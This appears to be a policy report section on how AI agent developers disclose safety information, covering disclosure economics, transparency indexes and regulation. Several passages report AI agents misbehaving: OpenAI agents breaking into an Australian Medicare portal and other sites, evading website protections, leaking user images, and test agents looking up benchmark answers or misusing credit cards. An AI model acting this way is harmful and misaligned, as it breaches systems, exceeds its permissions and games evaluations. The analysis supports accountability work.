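Developers could give several innocent reasons for the gaps. One is that the model maker has already done the testing. HubSpot, for example, doesn't need to repeat OpenAI's tests of whether a model will help someone build a weapon. But this reason doesn't cover what HubSpot adds to the model, which HubSpot is much better placed to test than OpenAI.

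Compliance culture is probably the strongest explanation for what the enterprise platforms publish. Twenty-five of the 30 products list at least one compliance standard, but only five disclose internal safety results. Large customers have asked software suppliers for security certificates for years, and suppliers know how to produce them. If customers don't ask how an agent behaves when it reads a malicious email, a supplier gains little by publishing the answer. Suppliers may also share test reports privately with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and the Index would not include these reports. They would help large buyers, but not small ones or the people who receive the agent's messages.

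The risk of helping attackers is a fair reason to withhold the exact wording of a successful attack, particularly before a fix is ready, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of attacks tried, the share that succeeded or the name of the testing company. ChatGPT Agent's system card shows that a developer can publish safety results for a web-browsing agent and still sell it.

Language barriers explain little for this sample, since most of the developers are American and Mandarin speakers checked the Chinese documents. Lack of money doesn't explain much either, because the selection rules favour large companies. The cost of testing may be an obstacle for small developers outside the Index.

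Many companies offer certificates and general policies where a buyer needs tests of the agent, and some of these companies probably know that such documents are no substitute. The evidence supports criticizing them for this, but not accusing them of safety-washing, which implies an intention to mislead. The Index does not record intentions, and a company has the same empty field whether it never tested its agent, hid bad results, or gave good results only to its customers.

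Staufer and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that people could cite the Index selectively to legitimise inadequate safety measures. A developer could truthfully advertise that its agent has information in half of the safety fields, even if that information consisted of an optional guardrail, a bug bounty, a benchmark score and two security incidents.

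## Can developers' own statements be relied on?

The AI Agent Index relies mostly on developers' own statements. A safety statement can mislead because it is deliberately false, incomplete or out of date, or because it describes the base model rather than the agent built on it.

Developers' statements can leave out incidents, as OpenAI's did with DseWiki, a German site for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the site as their own noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. OpenAI officials knew about the episode but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said that the activity wasn't a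 security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It promised criteria for such cases only afterwards, so readers of its earlier reports could not know what it had left out.

Other statements go out of date, sometimes within days. In late September 2026, OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of organisations about improper activity by its agents, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*. By 2 October the number was more than 100, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). The earlier figure may well have been right at the time, but a week later it was too low. Safety tests go out of date more slowly. For Claude Code, the Index cites the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which stays the same however often Anthropic updates the product.

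That card is also about the model rather than the agent. Even if every detail is accurate, a customer may not learn from it whether Claude Code's permission settings work. A similar mismatch can arise between a company's public and internal agents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes it as an internal agent without the safeguards typical of public models. Documentation for ChatGPT Agent would not have covered it.

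The evidence that a developer made an untrue statement is more disputed. It comes from Cloudflare's 2025 report *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues. If the report is right, Perplexity's published list of crawlers did not fully account for its traffic. Perplexity denies the report's claim.

A law against false statements would have made no difference to the wiki, the outdated count or the system card.

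### Should buyers treat silence as bad news?

Most omissions would be harmless if buyers could correctly treat a seller's silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that they can under certain conditions. The seller must know the product's quality, be able to prove it at no cost, and be unable to get away with lying. Buyers must know all this and draw the right conclusion.

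Suppose there are five agents whose safety ranges from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every developer is silent, buyers can only assume the average, which is 3. The developers of agents 4 and 5 can get more by proving their quality, so they do. Buyers then realise that the silent agents must be 1, 2 or 3, and the process continues:

| Agents still silent | What buyers pay for a silent agent | Who gains by disclosing |
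|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Nobody has to require disclosure, because each developer that discloses puts pressure on the next to do the same. Eventually only the developer of the worst agent stays silent, which reveals that its agent is the worst.

The market for AI agents does not look like this. At the end of 2025, 25 of the 30 products in the Index had no published internal safety results. If all the conditions held, only the worst product would lack published results, so at least one of the conditions must fail.

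One failure is that buyers can't easily verify safety claims. If agent 1's developer can claim a 5 without anyone finding out, buyers will ignore such claims and go back to paying 3 for every agent. Agent 5's developer then has no reason to publish its results. A security certificate such as SOC 2 is easier to believe because an outside accountant has examined the company, which may be one reason suppliers publish so many. A customer has no comparable way to check a claim that an agent resists 99% of prompt injections.

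Testing also costs money. Suppose it costs 1.2 to prove an agent's quality. Agent 5's developer still discloses, since it keeps 3.8 instead of 3. The remaining silent agents are worth 2.5 on average, so agent 4's developer also discloses and keeps 2.8. That lowers the price of a silent agent to 2, but agent 3's developer would keep only 1.8 after paying for the test, so it stays silent. Buyers can no longer tell a middling product from the worst. The example also leaves out that a developer that hasn't paid to test its agent doesn't know how safe it is, so when it stays silent, it may not be hiding a bad result.

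Buyers may not notice silence, either. Suppose half of them keep paying 3 for any silent agent, and a developer earns the average of what the two halves pay. Once only agents 1 and 2 are silent, attentive buyers pay 1.5 and the average is 2.25, so agent 2's developer earns more by staying silent than by proving a quality of 2. Jin, Luca and Martin ran a laboratory game of this kind in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player knew a number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. Players with low numbers often said nothing, and the players guessing those numbers were not suspicious enough.

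A catalogue can mark gaps, such as the missing information on Comet's containment, that customers might not notice when they read the developer's own pages. It can't lower the cost of testing or prove that a claim is true. An empty field is therefore weak evidence against a small company that may never have run a test, but stronger evidence against a large company that publishes capability scores for the same agent.

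### Testing statements against behaviour

Cloudflare's experiment shows how outsiders can check a developer's statement cheaply. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they blocked both of its declared programs. Corral and colleagues bought several new web domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody had publicised. They used robots.txt to tell all automated visitors to stay away, and blocked Perplexity's declared programs with firewall rules. When they asked Perplexity's answer engine about the sites, it gave detailed information about their exact content.

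When the researchers blocked Perplexity's declared programs, requests arrived from what looked like Chrome on a Mac, using changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. They attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network to this undeclared traffic, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared program. When they also blocked the undeclared traffic, Perplexity's answers became vaguer, which suggests that this traffic had supplied the detail.

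Cloudflare gave ChatGPT the same test as Perplexity. ChatGPT's program read the robots.txt file and stopped, and no other visitor appeared in its place, which shows that an AI company can pass the test. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* reports Perplexity's reply. Besides defending its assistant as acting for users, the company said that Cloudflare had confused Perplexity with up to 6 million daily requests of unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a company that provides web browsers for AI agents. iTnews also points out that Cloudflare has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for managing bots.

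The point about BrowserBase could undermine Cloudflare's estimate of traffic volume, which relied on machine learning to identify the requests. It does much less to explain the test sites, because Perplexity answered questions about their content when hardly anyone outside Cloudflare knew they existed. If BrowserBase had fetched those pages for Perplexity, the traffic would still be related to Perplexity. Acting for users also doesn't explain why the requests changed their name after a block. Cloudflare has the stronger argument, although it doesn't report how many test sites or questions it used.

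The experiment tested Perplexity's answer engine, not the Comet browser, and at only one point in time. Corral and colleagues expected the behaviour to change once they published. ChatGPT's good result is limited in the same way. Gândul reports that, a year later, OpenAI found that some of its other agents had tried to get past websites' protections.

Researchers have tested self-declared information on a much larger scale in Apple's App Store. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label stating what data an app collects, and it publishes the labels without validating them. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) used language models to compare the labels of about 475,000 apps with the apps' privacy policies. Of the apps whose labels said they collected no data, 97% had a policy indicating that they collected some.

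In some of those 97% of cases, the label may be right and the policy wrong, because many developers copy their policies from templates or write one policy to cover everything the company does. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, avoided this problem by recording what 1,687 apps transmitted. At least 276 of them (16%) sent data that their labels did not declare. The researchers opened the apps without using them, so the true share is probably higher. *Lalaine* (2022) examined the code and data flows of 5,102 apps, and checked purposes as well as types of data. For example, an app might declare that it collects the user's location to show a map, but also use it for advertising.

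Earlier research discussed in *Honesty is the Best Policy* fits the economists' argument fairly well. Very few developers created labels voluntarily, and demand fell for apps whose labels disclosed sensitive data. When Apple began requiring a label before an app could be updated, more apps had labels, but the developers who had held out probably under-reported what they collected. Compulsory declarations for AI agents could likewise leave fewer empty fields in the Index without guaranteeing that the new entries were true. Neither error rate carries over directly to agents, because their developers would be answering different questions. It is also easier to check whether an app transmits a location than whether an agent's guardrails work.

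Independent testing of agents exists, but most of it measures performance. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the most useful example to follow. For the paper *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times with nine models, for about $40,000. They then used a language model to search the logs for behaviour that customers would not see from success rates alone. Some agents had looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and some had misused credit cards when booking flights.

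The leaderboard mostly tests models in researchers' own scaffolding, so it doesn't test the claims HubSpot and Perplexity publish about their finished products. Testing finished products at a similar cost per run looks feasible for consumer agents, but would be harder for enterprise platforms, where testers would often need the vendor's permission.

### How did incidents come to light in 2026?

Incidents offer another way to judge developers' statements, because the dates show how long a company kept quiet about what it knew. In the Medicare case, the Australian parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age used them to reconstruct the timeline:

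| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
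| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

For most of this time, OpenAI apparently didn't know there was anything to report. It found the incident during a review of billions of test and training runs. The 29 days between its internal record and its email are harder to defend. It also sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The government was responsible for the last nine days.

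Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. They describe a similar delay at Google, whose Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

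Even an honest and prompt developer can only disclose what it has found. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported on 25 September, in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, that OpenAI was still trying to establish everything its agents had done, two months after it disclosed their attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That day OpenAI announced that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It declined to say when, or whether the images showed identifiable people. OpenAI expected its review of roughly 50 petabytes of data to take months, and any total published before the review ends is a minimum.

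OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages. On 16 September it published six reports of misbehaviour, the earliest dating from October 2025, and a framework for disclosing more. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. A case can qualify even if it harmed no one, according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). Having stated criteria is an improvement, and they would make the DseWiki episode hard to leave out. But OpenAI still chooses the cases, and it warned that the first six did not show the full range or severity of what the framework covers.

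### Reasons for withholding information

Developers have some good reasons, including security, not to publish everything they know. In the Medicare case, others might have used the same route if OpenAI had announced the breach before Services Australia took the portal offline. This justifies a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the agency, which couldn't fix the weakness until it knew about it.

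OpenAI also declined to name all the organisations it had notified, because several had asked for confidentiality. It said each should decide whether and when to go public, since some might want to repair a flaw first and others might conclude that the agent had only read public information. That is reasonable for a private company that suffered no harm, but less convincing for a public agency, whose citizens have their own interest in knowing. Pressure for secrecy can also come from outside the developer. In the Medicare case, an Australian official planned to ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent.

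Trade secrets are usually a weaker reason for withholding information. A developer's standing instructions, detection methods and scaffolding design may have commercial value and could be copied by a rival, but a count of failed tests gives a rival little to copy. California's SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI models, handles this conflict sensibly. It lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it requires them to publish, but they must explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

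Developers also worry that people will misread what they publish. OpenAI stressed that its six reports described individual cases, not how often its models misbehave. The concern is fair, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them and may appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Publishing the number of runs reviewed alongside the number of incidents would help. Anthropic did something close to this when it reported three incidents after a review of more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

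### What could make statements more reliable?

Four checks on what developers publish were in place or under discussion in late 2026.

| Check | Status | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false statements under SB 53 | In force in California since January 2026 | The state's attorney general |
| Reports to regulators under the EU code of practice | Voluntary code, backed by a law with enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office |
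| Outside auditors under the White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | An auditor for each company |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 | Third parties working inside the company |

SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not misstate how they follow their own safety frameworks. They can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

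In the economists' terms, such a penalty makes claims easier to believe by making lying expensive. But it applies to only a small part of what the Index records. The law defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would not normally cover a false claim that an agent never sends an email without approval, or most companies that build agents on someone else's model. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company with revenue in the billions.

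General consumer law covers more companies. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising its chatbot as a substitute for a human lawyer without testing whether it was one. The same approach could apply to untested claims about an agent's safety. But the agency must first choose to investigate, and a company can avoid the risk by making no specific claim.

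SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set a limit of 72 hours. OpenAI took at least 29 days in the Medicare case, but it did not necessarily break such a rule. Fischer and Presta write that all three laws define these incidents narrowly, and that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition.

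The EU relies more on reports to regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which commits them to reporting security incidents and taking corrective action, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

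The early results are mixed. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic both told them about their summer hacking incidents before these became public. OpenAI also filed a report about DseWiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after the press found out. Confidential reports may well help a regulator, but they don't help buyers or the researchers filling in the Index.

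The AI Office can demand more information than a company volunteers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about safety and outside evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers aren't enough. The power to fine companies for incomplete answers is especially useful because it covers omissions as well as lies.

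By October the Commission had judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts of their incidents insufficient and asked both companies for more, but it had not found a violation. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to models still in testing, while a Commission official argued that it does once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the duty to report may not cover the internal agents behind many of the 2026 incidents.

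The AI Office also has sources other than the developers. Engineers and contractors can report anonymously through its whistleblower tool, which could reveal omissions that no outside test would find. A company that builds on another's model can complain if the model's maker withholds information it is required to share. A firm like HubSpot could file such a complaint about its supplier, though it might hesitate to accuse a company its product depends on. Members of the public also have a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of model makers.

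Outside auditors would check a company's statements before anything goes wrong. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No law requires the companies to follow the accord. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to legal standards and can be sued. There are no comparable standards yet for auditors of AI agents.

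Embedded evaluators would work inside a company and see its systems and records directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them on 12 September as part of a plan to slow AI development. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the idea on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could compare a public statement with the internal evidence, which neither the Index nor Cloudflare can do. Their usefulness would depend heavily on whom they were allowed to tell. An evaluator who saw OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach on 12 August could have warned Services Australia the next day if the terms of the job had permitted it.

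## What has scoring developers on transparency shown?

Researchers can also press developers to disclose more by scoring them in public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) has scored companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that agents run on, since 2023. Some of these companies have responded by publishing information for the first time. But the average score has moved mainly because the scoring method and the list of companies changed, so it doesn't reliably show whether the industry is becoming more open.

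### How a company gets its score

The FMTI has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each a piece of information that a company either discloses or does not. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who introduced it in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), sorted the indicators into three groups that follow a model from its raw materials to its effects. The 2025 edition keeps these groups:

| Group | Indicators | Subjects | Example |
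|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, computing power, cost | What the model cost to build |
| Model | 30 | Design, abilities, risks, release | Which outside bodies tested the model before release |
| Downstream | 36 | Use, monitoring, policies | How often the company enforces its usage policy |

For this edition, Wan and colleagues asked each of 23 companies to write a report on its flagship model, with an answer for every indicator. Seven did so, and the researchers used public documents to write reports for six others. They left out the remaining ten.

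An AI agent searched the same sources for those six companies. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight others that people had found. The human searchers had overlooked something on about one indicator in eight, though not all of it would have earned a point. The AI Agent Index relies on a similar kind of search, so some of its "None found" fields are probably mistakes.

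Two researchers then scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Every company received its draft score and had a week to respond, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points.

A company's final score is the number of indicators it meets. Each indicator counts the same, so a company gets as much credit for naming the supplier of its computing power as for showing how well its safeguards work.

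### Has the industry become more open?

The FMTI has had three editions, and the one from December 2025 appears to be the latest.

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

The lowest score was 12 in 2023 (Amazon) and 14 in 2025 (Midjourney and xAI). Companies have been secretive about training data in every edition. In 2025 they met only 15% of the indicators on the data's size and contents, 25% of those on how people use the model, and 26% of those on computing power. They did best on safeguards for people who build products on the model (75%) and on release practices and usage policies (69% each).

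The 21-point rise from 2023 to 2024 was on the same indicators, but the researchers had changed how they gathered evidence. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked 19 companies for reports and scored the 14 that supplied one. In these reports, companies disclosed previously unpublished information for an average of 16.6 indicators, and the researchers then made it public. If each of these indicators earned a point, they account for most of the rise. The public did gain this information, but the rise doesn't show that companies had become more open without being asked.

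The announcement of the next edition, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), presented a 17-point fall in the mean as an industry trend. The published scores make it possible to split that fall into three parts:

| Companies and scores included | Mean | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in the 2024 edition | 58 | |
| The nine that were also in the 2025 edition, with their 2024 scores | About 55 | −3 |
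| The same nine, with their 2025 scores | 49 | −6 |
| Those nine and the four newcomers, with their 2025 scores | 41 | −8 |

Only about a third of the fall comes from companies that were in both editions. The rest happened because relatively open companies left and four companies with an average score of 21.5 joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI).

Even that third is hard to interpret, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped writing their own reports. The other seven, which wrote reports in both years, lost only one or two points on average.

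Individual companies' scores changed much more than this. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

The best evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, and AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Neither gave this information for its newer model in 2025. Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted a report, compared with 30% in 2025. One company that declined said it was not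 an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

### Did the scores cause any disclosure?

Some companies have responded to the FMTI by disclosing new figures in reports written for it. IBM disclosed that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, and Writer said its own model cost $7 million to $8 million. No other company in the 2025 edition disclosed its costs, which are very hard to estimate from outside.

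Another example is protection against the theft of a model's weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, partly because some had made new disclosures for the FMTI. The two studies cover different companies and use different criteria, so the improvement is smaller than these figures suggest.

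It is less clear that the score itself persuades companies to disclose more, because the researchers also send them a detailed questionnaire and spend weeks discussing the answers. A request without a score might produce much of the same information. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while the other six averaged 25. Part of that gap reflects a general difference in openness, since the companies that wrote reports also averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the others, on six indicators that companies can meet only by releasing something public, such as a change log. But the gap is much wider on the full set of indicators, so the effort of answering seems to matter a great deal.

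The pressure also seems to work best on companies that already have a reason to be open. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which had the three highest scores, sell mainly to other businesses. Their customers may be liable if a model's training data was pirated, so these companies can win sales by being open. The five largest American developers in the edition (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

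Scores may also work indirectly, by giving campaigners information to use. Wang and colleagues describe Kogen's 2024 study of Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecoms companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen read its internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She found that the scores gave social movements clear, newsworthy information that they could adapt to their own purposes. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of the FMTI.

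### Scoring promises and practices

Wang and colleagues, two of whom also work on the FMTI, used similar methods to measure whether companies kept eight commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%.

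A company could score low in this study without breaking a promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A high score can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no models that produce either and got those points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. The commitments were often worded so vaguely that the two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of decisions, compared with 89.4% for the FMTI.

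The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on judgement. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has experts grade companies' practices from A+ to F. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival.

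Expert graders can penalise a company for weakening a policy, which a count of published documents would not show. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. A company that replaced a strict pause policy with a lax one could keep the same FMTI score, provided it published both. But outsiders cannot check expert grades as easily as they can check whether a document exists.

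The three projects produce very different rankings:

| Company | FMTI score, December 2025 | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 53% | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 41 | 77% | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | 83% | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Not a signatory | F |
| Meta | 31 | 67% | D+ |

Some of the differences come from the dates, but most come from what each project measures. OpenAI met none of the FMTI's indicators on computing power and 8% of those on how it acquires data, but 60% of those on risks and 80% of those on the model's safeguards. DeepSeek is more open about how it builds its models than about their risks. Which company is most transparent therefore depends on what is measured. None of these projects measures how safe a product is in use, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026)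 makes the same point about the institute's grades.

### What happens when agents get a score?

Readers can give each agent in the AI Agent Index an overall score by counting the safety fields in which Staufer and colleagues found information, though neither edition provides such a score. On this count, Claude Code scores 8 out of 8, and Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer score 1 each. The average is 3.5, with chat applications averaging 4.5, browser agents 3.2 and enterprise platforms 2.7.

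One problem with this count is that Manus gets its only point for a known incident.

More generally, reasonable changes to the scoring rules can reverse a ranking. The table below shows three imaginary agents, each with information in some of the eight safety fields. "Strong" means the evidence describes the agent as customers receive it. "Weak" means a document exists but covers something else, such as the base model or a safeguard that is off by default.

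| Safety field | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Sandboxing | Strong | None found | Strong |
| Risks evaluated | None found | Strong | None found |
| Internal safety results | None found | Weak | Strong |
| Third-party testing | None found | Weak | None found |
| Benchmarks | Weak | None found | None found |
| Bug bounty | Weak | None found | None found |
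| Known incidents | Weak | None found | None found |
| **Fields with any information** | **5** | **4** | **3** |
| **Same, with test results counted double** | **5** | **6** | **4** |
| **Fields with strong evidence** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

A simple count puts Agent A first. If internal results and third-party testing count double because they are the most useful to a buyer, Agent B comes first. If only strong evidence counts, Agent C comes first and Agent A last. The agents are the same in all three rankings, and a developer could defend whichever scoring rule suited its product.

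The same thing can happen to real products. Three of Claude Code's fields rely on its base model's system card, so under the stricter rule its score would fall from 8 to 5 at most. That is still above the current average, but the rule would lower other products' scores too.

### Should agents have scores?

The first objection to scoring is that companies that know the indicators can aim for points rather than useful disclosure. In its 2024 FMTI disclosure, AI21 Labs reported training its model on 768 chips of one kind and 2,048 of another. In 2025 it gave only an approximate total and a rough split for its newer model, and the loss of detail did not affect its score. Since 2025, companies can also earn some points by stating that they lack the information and naming who has it. That is fair to a company that rents its computing power, but readers still don't learn how much energy the model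 used.

Some efforts to fit the criteria are harmless. IBM copied the format of the FMTI's sample answers in almost all of its report, which made it easier to compare with others. The danger is greater when developers can easily meet an indicator without doing the underlying work. For example, an agent developer could fill the bug bounty field with an email address.

Scores also look more precise than they are. Google's 41 and Amazon's 39 in the 2025 FMTI are effectively the same, since scores rose by almost ten points on average while companies were responding to their drafts. The paper gives Anthropic's score as 46 in some places and 43 in another, and only 46 fits the published mean. Letter grades exaggerate small differences at the boundaries. xAI got an F in the AI Safety Index with 0.65 points, when 0.7 would normally be a D−. An agent score based on only eight fields would be cruder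 still, since one doubtful note would account for an eighth of the total.

These are good reasons for Casper and colleagues and their successors to have published descriptions without scores, but there are also strong arguments for scoring. Few buyers will read eight fields for each of 30 products, and a company is more likely to notice that it came last than that a table has gaps. Scores also make it easy to identify a competitor that does better. IBM met all 34 upstream indicators, which makes it harder for other companies to claim that nobody can disclose such things. They could reply that IBM has fewer secrets to protect because its model cost only $10 million, but this is a weak excuse for withholding safety results.

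The other main benefit of scoring is tracking changes over time, but the FMTI shows that this is easily lost. Its 2025 edition replaced or revised 91 indicators in one year, which made it more useful on its own but much less useful for comparison with earlier editions. A score for agents could keep a fixed core of indicators and add others separately. When the rules changed, researchers could score the same products under the old and new rules for one year to show how much of any difference came from the rules.

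A single score for each agent seems premature, but two subtotals would be useful. One would count documented protections (guardrails, sandboxing and a bug bounty) and the other evidence of testing (risks evaluated, internal results and third-party testing). Benchmarks and incidents would appear beside them, unscored. In the example above, Agent A would get 3 out of 3 for protections and 0 out of 3 for testing, while Agent B would get 1 and 3. A buyer would see that A's developer describes its safeguards but publishes no evidence that they work. The subtotals would need a rule for weak evidence, and the safest is to give it no points.

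### What would an agent score need?

A company's FMTI score cannot be used as a score of its agents. IBM has the highest FMTI score on record, but its watsonx agents have no documented stop option. HubSpot makes agents but no foundation model, so the FMTI wouldn't cover it. Only one of the FMTI's 100 indicators is specifically about agents, and it covers which protocols a model supports for connecting to tools and other agents.

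Some FMTI indicators would work for agents with little change, such as those on bug bounties, change logs and the reporting of security incidents. An agent score would also need indicators that a model score lacks:

| Subject | What a developer would have to publish to earn the point |
|---|---|
| Base model | The model and version the agent uses, and a promise to tell customers when either changes |
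| Tests of the whole agent | Safety results for the product with its usual tools and permissions, with the version and date |
| Prompt injection | The number of attacks tried and the share that succeeded |
| Default access | What the agent can read and change before the customer adjusts any settings |
| Approval | Which actions always need a person's approval, and whether customers can turn this off |
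| Stopping | How to stop one run without stopping every agent, and what happens to unfinished work |
| Records | Whether customers receive a full log of each run, and how long they can keep it |
| Identification | How the agent identifies itself to websites and to people who receive its messages |
| Responsibility | Which safeguards the model maker, the developer and the customer must each provide |

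Each of these requires a specific fact, so a general statement about responsible AI would receive no credit. Most also require the developer to describe the default settings. This matters for enterprise platforms because customers can build both harmless and dangerous agents with the same product.

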